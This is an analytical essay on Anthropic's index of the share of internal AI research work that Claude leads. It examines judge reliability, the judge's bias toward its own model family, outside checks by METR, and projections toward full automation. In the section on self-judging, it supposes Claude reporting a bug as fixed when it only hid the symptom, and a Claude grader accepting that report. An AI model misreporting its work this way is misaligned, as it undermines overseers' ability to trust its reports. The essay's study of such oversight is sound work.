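A clear benefit of grading both months in retrospect is that the same judge can apply the same instructions to each. If people had graded February's tasks at the time, they might have called one "led by Claude" because the result was impressive for the time, then graded the same work as "collaborates" by August.

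The main weakness is the records, which would be less detailed for February than for August if employees handed more of their work to agents as the year went on. The judge would then miss more of Claude's part in February's work than in August's. The judge can also identify the month from dates and model names, which may bias it toward giving older models less credit. Both problems would make February's figure too low and overstate the growth since then.

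Anthropic or an outside evaluator could test for this fairly easily. They could remove dates and model names from the evidence and see whether the grades change. They could also delete August's records until they are as sparse as February's, then grade August again. If Claude's share for August fell from 26% to, say, 20%, some of the apparent growth would come from better record-keeping.

Staff ratings are of limited use for February. Staff recalling in late summer how closely they directed Claude in the winter will probably compare it with how they work now, and may exaggerate the difference.

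### Agreement between Claude and staff

Anthropic reported that the judge and the staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same work chose the same level only 35% of the time.

Part of the gap is arithmetic, so the gap alone doesn't show that Claude grades better than Anthropic's staff do. When two employees disagree, the judge can still match one of them. If it matched both whenever they agreed and one of them whenever they didn't, it would match 67.5% of individual ratings (35% plus half of 65%).

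A judge can also score well by always choosing the middle of the range. Suppose that for every task, half the staff would say AL3, a quarter AL2 and a quarter AL4. Two employees picked at random would agree 37.5% of the time. A judge that answered AL3 every time, without reading any evidence, would match them 50% of the time and never be more than one level off. The actual judge's 59% is higher, so the judge probably did pick up real differences between tasks, provided both of Anthropic's figures cover the same work.

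The 97% is much weaker evidence, because most of August's grades fall on two neighbouring levels, with 26% at AL4 and at least 64% at AL3. If the staff's ratings had the same spread, a judge that always answered AL3 would be within one level of them at least 90% of the time. It would also match them exactly at least 64% of the time, more often than the real judge did. The 97% does rule out frequent large errors, such as a grade of AL1 for work that the staff thought Claude had led.

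Statisticians deal with this problem by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept the same overall mix of levels but assigned them to tasks at random. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

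The calculation needs each rater's mix of levels. For the judge, the table below uses 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and, for simplicity, the remaining 10% at AL2. For the staff, it uses two invented mixes. The first matches the judge's, and the second is wider, with 5% at AL1, 20% at AL2, 40% at AL3, 30% at AL4 and 5% at AL5.

| Comparison | Reported | Chance, if staff have the judge's mix | Chance, if staff have the wider mix |
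|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and staff, same level | 59% | 49% (κ = 0.20) | 35% (κ = 0.37) |
| Judge and staff, within one level | 97% | 95% | 84% |
| Two employees, same level | 35% | 49% (κ = −0.27) | 30% (κ = 0.08) |

The negative kappa in the last row suggests that the staff's ratings were more spread out than the judge's, since colleagues who rate the same work should not agree less often than chance. On the wider mix, the judge and the staff agree clearly more often than chance, but not enough to make the grade of a single node reliable. Two employees barely agree with each other more often than chance. If the real figures are similar, the staff ratings are too noisy to show whether the judge is good or merely acceptable, because even a perfect judge would often disagree with them. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would make better use of the six levels but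 would not reduce the noise in the ratings.

Agreement rates also don't show whether the judge rated tasks higher or lower than staff did, and the 26% depends heavily on this. Only disagreements about whether a task reached AL4 affect that figure. Suppose, for simplicity, that all tasks count equally. If every one-level disagreement were a task that the judge put at AL3 and staff put at AL4, the staff's figure for the share that Claude leads would be 64%. If staff had put at AL3 everything that the judge put at AL4, their figure would be zero. If disagreements about AL4 were equally common in both directions, it would be 26%. The two extremes are unlikely, but all three cases are compatible with agreement rates of 59% and 97%. Comparing the share of work that staff rated as led by Claude with the judge's share would be more informative than either agreement rate.

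### What grading errors do to the index

Grading errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. Suppose Claude leads 20% of the tasks, and the judge grades 15% of those too low and 10% of the others too high. The index would then correctly count 17% of all tasks as led by Claude and wrongly count another 8%, for a total of 25%. It would be too high even though the judge makes mistakes more often on tasks Claude leads, because there are four times as many other tasks.

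In general, if *T* is the true share, *u* the fraction of led tasks graded too low and *o* the fraction of other tasks graded too high, then

index = *T*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *T*)*o*.

With the same error rates, a reading of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 21%. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true share is 40%. Above that, the index reads too low, so a true share of 60% would appear as 55%. A judge with constant error rates would therefore overstate automation at first, understate it later and make its growth look slower than it was.

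February's figure provides a check on this example. If the judge wrongly promoted 10% of the tasks that Claude doesn't lead, the index would have been about 10% in February even if Claude had led none. Anthropic reported less than 1%, so the judge doesn't promote a tenth of all tasks regardless of what they are.

It doesn't rule out a judge that makes mistakes only on close calls. Such a judge might promote a fifth of the tasks just below AL4 and none further down. If half of the tasks that Claude didn't lead in August were close calls, the judge would have promoted a tenth of all the tasks Claude didn't lead, as in the example. If only 4% of February's tasks were close calls, its errors would have added just 0.8 points that month, and the same judge would have produced both readings.

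That defence of the error rates works only if few tasks were near the boundary in February. The share of February's work at AL3 would help show whether that was so. In the example, the judge promotes tasks amounting to 8 percentage points of August's work. If about 70% of the work that month was truly at AL3, the judge promoted about one in nine of those tasks. If 40% of February's work had already been at AL3, the same rate would have added more than 4 points to that month's reading. A reading below 1% would then show that the judge was more accurate than the example assumes, unless the thin records had lowered February's grades.

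Either way, most of the growth is probably real. Errors could account for all of it only if the judge wrongly promoted about a quarter of August's tasks and almost none of February's. The close-call explanation also requires a large amount of work to have moved from well below AL4 to just below it, which would itself be a large increase in automation. I trust the exact level much less, because moderate errors shift it by five points in the example, and the agreement rates don't rule out errors of that size.

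### Claude as its own judge

The most obvious objection to the index is that Claude grades Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) lists this among the measure's limits. Anthropic has used Claude as a grader before. In *When AI builds itself*, a Claude judge decided whether coding sessions with Claude had succeeded. For 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another Claude judge decided whether the researcher or a Claude model had the better idea of what to do next.

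Favouritism would directly affect that second comparison, because the judge chose between a human's answer and Claude's. The index instead measures who did the work and under how much direction, and a judge could prefer Claude's writing to an engineer's without believing that Claude had done more of the work. But some of the evidence is likely to be text that Claude wrote, including the research agent's findings and Claude's reports on finished work. A Claude judge may find Claude's fluent account of a successful repair more convincing than an engineer's brief remark that she had to redo half of it.

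Recent research finds that many models, but not all, favour their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found it in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two weaker Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences ranging from −38% to +90% on one dataset. These findings are too mixed to show whether a Claude judge overrates Claude, or by how much. The studies also tested older models than the ones Anthropic used in 2026, and mostly concerned the quality of answers.

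The judge may be a different version of Claude from the one that did the work, so bias towards a model's relatives also matters. The evidence is mixed. *Play Favorites* found no such bias in the Llama and Mistral families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found self-preference in every model it examined. It also found that models built on Qwen favoured a relative in nine of the twelve pairings of different models. The closest parallel to the index may be a 2026 result by Pombal and colleagues, cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), that judges favoured their own family even when they graded against a rubric, a written set of criteria. The six automation levels are also a rubric.

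Family preference could also distort the trend. If a recent Claude model graded both months, it was probably more similar to the Claude that worked in August than to the one that worked in February. If its bias was stronger towards more similar models, it would inflate August's grades a little more than February's. An equal bias towards every Claude model would distort the comparison less, although the judge's errors would still grow as more work approached the boundary.

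Removing Claude's name from the evidence might not solve the problem. *UDA* cites earlier research which found that large models favoured their own answers when the answers were anonymous, and did so less when the real names were shown. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce the bias through the style of the responses and the data used late in training. For the index, an evaluator could have another model rewrite all the evidence in the same plain style, or swap the roles in a sample of cases so that the engineer appears to have done Claude's part. If the judge measures only who did what, the shares it assigns should swap too.

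Anthropic concedes that the judge and the model it grades may share errors. Shared errors can make a grade too high even when the judge has no preference for Claude. Suppose Claude reports that it has fixed a bug when it has only hidden the symptom, and an engineer later fixes the bug without mentioning it on Slack. A judge with the same blind spot would accept the report and grade the task as led by Claude. Averaging several runs of the same judge wouldn't help, because it would tend to make the same mistake each time.

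The staff ratings are a partial safeguard, since the engineer remembers the second repair. They would be more useful if Anthropic examined the cases where staff and the judge disagreed and recorded which had missed something. A few dozen of these cases might show whether the judge tends to give too much weight to Claude's claims.

### Checks from outside

Anthropic's longer-term answer is to have others check the judge. Park writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that verifying the index from outside would require third parties or other companies' models to validate the judge.

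Using another company's model as the judge would remove the family connection, but that model could still share some of Claude's errors. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to themselves, even outside their own family. Anthropic is also unlikely to want to send a competitor the evidence for the grades, which includes internal messages about unreleased models. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own servers. Using several judges from different developers would be better still, because a grade they all agree on is less likely to result from one model's quirks.

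Anthropic has begun to carry out its plan to embed outside evaluators, who would also monitor the index. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the METR team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architectures, but METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified.

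With that access, checking the grades would be manageable. The evaluators could draw a few hundred tasks at random, collect their own evidence and grade the tasks without seeing the judge's answers. If their answer on whether Claude led a task differed from the judge's for 20% of tasks, a sample of 500 would show the net effect on the index to within about four percentage points. Collecting their own evidence would be important because reusing the research agent's evidence would let them check the judge but not find what the agent had missed.

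The day before Anthropic published the index, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company for such work, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

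The lack of authority seems less serious for the index than for a safety inspection, because regrading requires access and the freedom to publish but no power to stop anything. The social ties could matter more, because the difference between "collaborates" and "leads" is often a judgement call. A second evaluator with no such ties could grade part of the same sample. METR has also shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

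On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions could limit a check of the index, although evaluators could publish how often they disagreed with the judge, and in which direction, without describing any tasks.

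Neither of METR's November publications was intended to regrade the index. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that an outside evaluator had regraded it, or that Anthropic had given its evidence to another company's model.

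## What changed between February and August, and how far it can be projected

In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4 ("leads"), at least 64% was at AL3 ("collaborates") and less than 10% was at AL2 or lower. None was at AL5 ("autonomous"). Grading errors could change the 26% figure by several percentage points, but the AL4 share rose by much more than that between February and August.

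The early part of the rise is less certain. IT之家 dates the figure of under 1% to February, but KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the starting point at 1% in March. If both are right, nearly all the growth came after March, but one of them may have the wrong month.

### The work Claude leads

Neither news report divides the 26% by kind of work. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, gives some idea of what Claude was leading by the spring. In April, for example, Claude did roughly AL4 work when it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

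Anthropic also found that its staff were using Claude for jobs that otherwise wouldn't have been done, such as building exploratory tools and doing clean-up that people had long put off. If the July task list includes jobs like these, part of the 26% is work that nobody at the company would have done a year earlier.

Claude was also strong at experiments where someone had already decided what to test and how to measure success. One employee said that people had the ideas and models implemented, tested and evaluated them about ten times faster than before. People still made most of the decisions about which problems mattered, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

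Claude was getting better at judgement too, but apparently more slowly. In Anthropic's study of researchers' wrong turns, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, suggested a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than researchers in general. In the six months to May, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that most of the 26% was engineering and well-defined experiments.

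Anthropic treats setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work. These tasks aren't necessarily the same as the less than 10% of work that was below AL3. A researcher who has Claude compare five possible experiments in detail and then picks one herself is setting direction, but may be working at AL3. Replacing a faulty chip by hand is AL0 work that doesn't involve setting direction.

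### New models and new habits

Anthropic's staff got several new models between February and August. According to METR, Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Research staff had Mythos Preview by March, when Anthropic polled them about it, and Opus 4.7 followed. By 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, was also ranking Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although the public could not use Fable 5 at the time.

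By August, staff may have had a stronger model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. It also mentions a system card (the report that a company publishes with a new model) from late September for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had probably been using internally for some time before then.

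| 2026 | Newest Claude models known | Share of AI R&D that Claude led | Other evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Under 1% | |
| March | Mythos Preview (internal use) | 1%, according to KSL | Median researcher estimates about four times the output |
| May | Opus 4.7 | | 76% success on the most open-ended coding tasks |
| June | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | | |
| August | Possibly unreleased models | 26% | Agents work six hours for each hour that employees work |

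The models probably mattered a lot, but access to a better one wasn't enough to raise Claude's share immediately. Researchers had Mythos Preview in March and already thought it made them several times as productive, yet Claude led only about 1% of the work that month, if the Reuters figure is right. People may at first have used the new model as they had used the old one, giving it one piece of a task at a time and checking each piece. An engineer can get far more done this way and still be at AL3, because she directs every step. Alternatively, most researchers may have gotten access only late in the month.

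Working habits did change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the rise can't be explained by Anthropic hiring more productive people. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the model inside it, and people may adopt a tool when they happen to have work that suits it.

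Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some had started building tools to make the agents' work easier to follow. An engineer with that much to read has to stop directing each step, whether or not Claude has improved. She instead gives Claude a goal and looks at the result, which moves her task from AL3 to AL4. Part of the rise could therefore come from people having too little time to direct Claude closely.

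Engineers can loosen their direction of Claude only to a point, because they would return to closer direction if the work kept failing. Anthropic reports that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less over the year to June, even on the most complex tasks. Better models would explain this decline well, but so would overloaded employees who no longer noticed what needed correcting.

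Weekly measurements of Claude's share would help to separate these explanations. If the share jumped in the weeks after staff got a new model and stayed flat in between, the models would be the main cause. If it kept climbing for months on the same model, tools and habits would matter more. With measurements only from winter and August, the most likely explanation is that better models made it possible to delegate whole tasks and that people took weeks or months to start doing so.

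### Many tasks crossing one line

Steady improvement in Claude's abilities, without any sudden change, can produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The index counts only tasks that cross a threshold, so it jumps when many tasks cross at about the same time.

Suppose every task has a score for how close Claude is to leading it, based perhaps on how much of the task Claude can finish and how often an engineer has to step in. A task counts as AL4 once its score passes a threshold. If Claude gets slightly better at everything each month, all the scores rise, but the index changes only when a task passes the threshold. The index therefore barely moves while most tasks are far below the threshold, even over months, and then climbs quickly as most of them pass it.

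As an illustration, assume that the scores follow a bell curve, with most tasks near the average and few far from it. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. For 1% of tasks to be above the AL4 line, the line has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average task. For 26%, it has to be 0.64 above. Going from 1% to 26% therefore takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, or 0.28 a month for six months. In symbols, the share that Claude leads *t* months after February is

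S(*t*) = Φ(−2.33 + 0.28*t*),

where Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below *z*.

The monthly shares from February to August would then be 1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%. The share would rise about 6 points in the first three months and 19 in the last three, even though Claude improves by the same amount every month.

Some evidence from Anthropic fits this pattern. The company describes the fall in corrections and takeovers as steady. It also reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, a rate that would increase it a little less than threefold in six months. Over the same half-year, the share of work that Claude led rose at least 26-fold. Both increases can reflect the same progress, because the share depends on how many tasks happen to be near the threshold at which Claude can lead them.

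Grouping the tasks into nodes makes the jump sharper, because each node gets a single level. Suppose that in every node Claude leads 40% of the jobs in one month and 60% in a later one. If the judge rates each node by the majority of its jobs, the share of nodes at AL4 rises from zero to 100%, while the share of jobs that Claude leads rises by only 20 percentage points. Real nodes differ too much to all change level together, but any group of similar nodes could.

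The bell curve also implies a share of work at AL3 or above in February, which fuller figures could test. If the share was 90% in August, moving every task back by 1.7 standard deviations puts it at about 34% in February. If it was 95% in August, the February share would be about 48%. A February share of, say, 80% would mean that the tasks hadn't all moved by the same amount. Claude would already have been collaborating on most of the work by then, and the change since would have been concentrated in moving from collaborating to leading.

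### Three ways to extend the trend

The share of work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in six months, or about 4.2 percentage points a month. At that rate, Claude would lead half the work by February 2027. This straight-line projection is the simplest one, and it assumes that a constant amount of work reaches AL4 each month, regardless of how many tasks are close to it.

The bell curve gives an earlier date because its densest part was still approaching the line in August. If the tasks kept moving at 0.28 standard deviations a month, the index would gain about 10 or 11 points a month in the autumn and pass 50% in November 2026.

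A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped model for the spread of a new technology, assumes that the odds grow by a constant factor each month. In February the odds that Claude led a given piece of work were 1 to 99, and in August they were 26 to 74, about 35 times as high. That is a factor of 1.8 a month, and at that rate the share would pass 50% in October.

The table extends all three from August, starting from exactly 1% in February. Each date is the first month in which the share reaches the given level.

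| Projection | October 2026 | December 2026 | February 2027 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 43% | 51% | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| Bell curve | 47% | 68% | 85% | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| Logistic curve | 53% | 79% | 92% | October 2026 | February 2027 |

The February and August readings aren't enough to tell which projection is best. Each of the three curves has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a speed, so it can pass exactly through any two points. The curves all match both readings, but the dates on which they reach 90% span ten months.

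A straight line from February would have reached about 5% in March, well above KSL's figure of 1%, which Reuters reported. The bell curve and the logistic curve would both have been at about 2%, or at 1% if February's share was around 0.4%. So the rise probably got faster at some point, provided that the March figure is a separate reading. But a rise in steps fits the three figures just as well. Claude's share could have stayed at 1% until a new model arrived in May, say, then climbed to 26% within weeks and stopped. It would then change little until the next model good enough to take on another group of tasks.

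Even a complete monthly series up to August might not show where the index is going. Suppose that Claude can learn to lead only 60% of the work, mostly engineering and well-defined experiments, and that the other 40% depends on judgement that it never acquires. If the 60% follows its own bell curve, the index still rises from 1% to 26%, and in every month it is within one percentage point of the path given by the single bell curve. It passes 50% in December 2026, only a month later than on that path, and then levels off at 60%.

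*When AI builds itself* includes this possibility among its scenarios. More computing power and data might not be able to produce a great researcher's judgement, and progress could level off as a result. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because every capability it could measure had kept improving and none of the curves had yet bent. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because in the 60% example the index wouldn't visibly bend before August either, and it would be well past 40% before the difference became obvious.

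### How low "under 1%" was

The February figure is also imprecise, because "under 1%" could mean 0.9% or almost nothing. This hardly affects the straight line, whose slope rises from 4.2 to 4.3 points a month if it starts from zero instead of 1%.

It affects the bell curve and the logistic curve much more, because both treat very small shares as very different from one another. To get from 0.1% to 26%, the bell curve has to shift by about 2.4 standard deviations rather than 1.7, so the implied rate of improvement is 45% higher. To get from 0.01% to 26%, it has to shift by 3.1. If February's share was exactly zero, neither curve fits, since neither ever reaches zero.

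Starting the bell curve from 0.1% brings the 50% date forward by only about three weeks, because Claude had already covered most of the distance to 50% by August. The effect grows for dates further ahead, which is a problem because February's grades are the least reliable. One or two nodes out of 378 would be enough to move the share from 0.1% to 0.5%, so a forecast for late 2027 could depend on how the judge interpreted a few old Slack threads.

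### What another reading could settle

Anthropic said it would publish its measures regularly, according to KSL. A December reading would easily separate the straight line, which predicts 43%, from the other two, which predict 68% and 79%, even with a grading error of five points. Telling the bell curve from the logistic curve would be harder, but they make similar predictions anyway.

Two later publications discuss the pace of development, but the quantities they cover cannot be converted into a share of work, so they cannot replace a new reading of the index. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Kaplan wrote about pretraining loss in December.

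A figure near 43% in December would fit the straight-line projection, but it could also result from a new task list or a coordinated slowdown, which Anthropic expects would shift its numbers.

### The gap between leading and full autonomy

In November 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data beyond all the 50% dates above. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd added that other methods gave similar results. Mowshowitz thought the graph was broadly in line with METR's estimate, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

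Todd's date for Claude leading the research is reasonable and even a little cautious. On the straight line, Claude would lead 68% of the work by June 2027, and on both of the other curves it would lead more than 98%. Only a plateau or a deliberate slowdown would keep it below half. In the example with a 60% ceiling, Claude would lead a majority of tasks by then, but people would still make nearly all the important choices, so the forecast could come true without much change in who sets the direction of research.

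The date for near full automation depends on what the phrase means. If it means that Claude leads nearly everything while people supervise, even a straight-line projection reaches it, with 93% at AL4 or above in December 2027. If it means that Claude works without people, the relevant level is AL5, where the only measurement so far is zero. A rising share at AL4 shows how fast tasks are reaching that level, but not how far away AL5 is.

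Because the share at AL5 was zero in August, the bell curve gives a rough minimum distance to that level. If all 378 of the finest nodes counted equally, a single node at AL5 would have produced a share of 0.26%. The true share must have been lower, which puts the AL5 line at least 2.8 standard deviations above the average task in August. If the average rises by 0.28 standard deviations a month, half the tasks would reach AL5 in June 2027 at the earliest, and 90% in November 2027 at the earliest. Each additional standard deviation of distance would delay both dates by about three and a half months. On these assumptions, Todd's forecast comes true only if the AL5 line is close to the minimum distance.

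Even the minimum is uncertain, because it assumes a February share of 1%. If the share was 0.1%, Claude was improving faster than the calculation assumes, and 90% of the tasks could reach AL5 as early as June 2027. The August reading sets no maximum, because it would have been zero whether the line was 3 standard deviations away or 10. At the slower rate, the average task would take 11 months to cover the shorter distance and three years to cover the longer one.

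A single curve may also not fit both steps. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 because Claude gets better at it and an engineer finds she can leave Claude to work alone for longer. The move to AL5 requires the company to stop asking for her approval, which is partly a decision about risk. Kaplan wrote in December that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A company that acts on this could keep a person in charge of every important task long after Claude could do the work without one. The AL5 share would then stay near zero while the AL4 share approached 100%. *When AI builds itself* includes such a scenario, in which AI development is mostly automated but people still choose directions and judge results.

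The shortage of attention, however, makes it more likely that work will move to AL5. If agents keep producing more than people can read, approval may become a formality for many small tasks, and a manager may reasonably decide to drop it for the safest ones. Small repairs would probably reach AL5 well before anything that affects the training of a new model. The share at AL5 could then grow quite quickly from routine work alone, without Claude coming much closer to designing its own successor.

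The frozen task list also limits what Todd's forecast implies. Nearly full automation of the July list by the end of 2027 would be remarkable, but the company's researchers could still have plenty of work that wasn't on the list.

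## From a share of the work to a speed of progress

How much Claude speeds up AI R&D depends on how much time each kind of work takes and how much of that time Claude saves, so a company where Claude leads 26% of the work isn't necessarily 26% faster. In February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, Amodei guessed in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Nearly all of that gain must have come from tasks that people still directed closely.

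### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic applies the idea to its own organisation, where the parts that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI affects a share *p* of working time and makes that part *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

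The sum in the outer brackets is the time the work takes now, as a fraction of the time it took before.

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and Claude now leads work that took 26 of them. If that work goes ten times as fast (an invented figure), it takes 2.6 hours. The other 74 hours don't change, so the project takes 76.6 hours, which is about 1.3 times as fast as before. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

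In August another 64% of the work was at "collaborates". If this part also runs 1.5 times as fast, an invented figure, its 64 hours become about 43. The 100-hour project then takes 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

The 26% of work that Claude leads matters less in this calculation than the "collaborates" work one level below it. If the work Claude leads took no time, the gain in the second illustration would rise from 1.8 to 1.9 times. If the "collaborates" work ran three times faster instead of 1.5 times, the gain would rise to 2.9 times.

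METR (2026) provides some evidence on realistic values of *s*. In a study of its own technical staff, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven people's work with Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Applied to 26% of the work, that range gives an overall gain of 1.1 to 1.3 times. Applying the same factors to the remaining work would be risky, because the seven people chose which tasks to give to Claude.

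### Old hours and new hours

Amdahl's law uses the share of time each part of the work took before AI sped anything up. The 26% may not be a share of time, depending on how Anthropic weights its nodes.

Suppose the 26% is instead a share of the hours people work now. If 26 hours of a 100-hour project would have been 260 without Claude, the whole project would have taken 334 hours. The gain is then 3.3 times instead of 1.3, with the same 26% and the same tenfold factor. Records of how researchers divided their time before and after they had AI, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed, would help show which calculation to use.

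The larger figure measures what Redwood Research calls "current work acceleration", or how much longer the company would have needed to do last week's work without AI. This measure is reasonable but overstates AI's benefit, because without AI the company would have chosen different work.

### More of what is cheap

For example, a researcher who works 40 hours a week used to spend four of them making four plots of her results. With Claude, each plot takes six minutes instead of an hour, so she now makes 40 plots in the same four hours. Doing this week's work by hand would take 76 hours, which makes her look 1.9 times as productive.

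But she used to stop at four plots, presumably because a fifth was worth less to her than an hour of other work. If she chooses sensibly now, each extra plot is worth at least the six minutes it takes. So the 36 extra plots are worth between 3.6 and 36 hours of her old work, and her real gain is a factor of 1.1 to 1.9.

For the same reason, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of AI use in May. It defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Someone who makes ten times as many plots could truthfully report a large gain in speed and a small one in value.

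The 800 API fixes that Claude made in April are a larger example of this problem. They greatly reduced the errors, so they should count for something, but counting them as four years saved would exaggerate the gain because nobody at Anthropic was going to spend that long on them. A more reliable API also probably does little to bring the next model closer.

### Review and compute

The law also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, but people have to check what Claude produces. In the first illustration, Claude saves 23.4 hours out of 100. If people spend ten extra hours on review, the overall speedup falls from 1.3 times to 1.15 times, and 23 extra hours would leave almost no speedup.

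Anthropic has given part of its code review to Claude, which now automatically reviews every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves most of them for people to find.

Experiments also need chips, and a training run doesn't finish sooner just because Claude wrote the code. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing an experiment and three days waiting for it to run. If Claude makes the writing ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from five days to 3.2, which is about 1.6 times as fast. She can start a second experiment while she waits, but only if chips are free. Once the company is using all its chips, better tools mostly lengthen the queue, unless they also help people choose better experiments or reduce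 the chip time each one needs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as this activity, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for each day that its human researchers do. Agents would then account for three quarters of the working days, but that doesn't make research four times as fast.

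### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figures on output are in its June essay. Claude's share of merged production code was more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work by themselves for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

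Together, the two figures imply that an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines, more than she wrote before she had any help. This is a little odd, since one Anthropic employee reported not having written code for about five months. Part of the explanation is that the remainder includes automatically generated files and some code that Claude wrote but the company did not record as Claude's. Claude's true share of the written code is therefore probably well above 80%.

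AI can write a high share of the code while raising productivity only modestly. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of committed code would then have to fall a long way, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge. Anthropic's evidence partly supports the objection, since many of its staff thought that Claude's code was roughly as good as human code by mid-2026. The support is only partial because well-written code can still do something that hardly anyone needs.

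### Kwa's estimate

On 8 July METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's attempt to estimate how much faster the eightfold increase made Anthropic's researchers. Kwa called this speedup researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. The conclusions were Kwa's own, and others at METR disagreed with them.

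Kwa started from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor *M* and the other work stays the same, the uplift is *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 50%, that gives 2.83.

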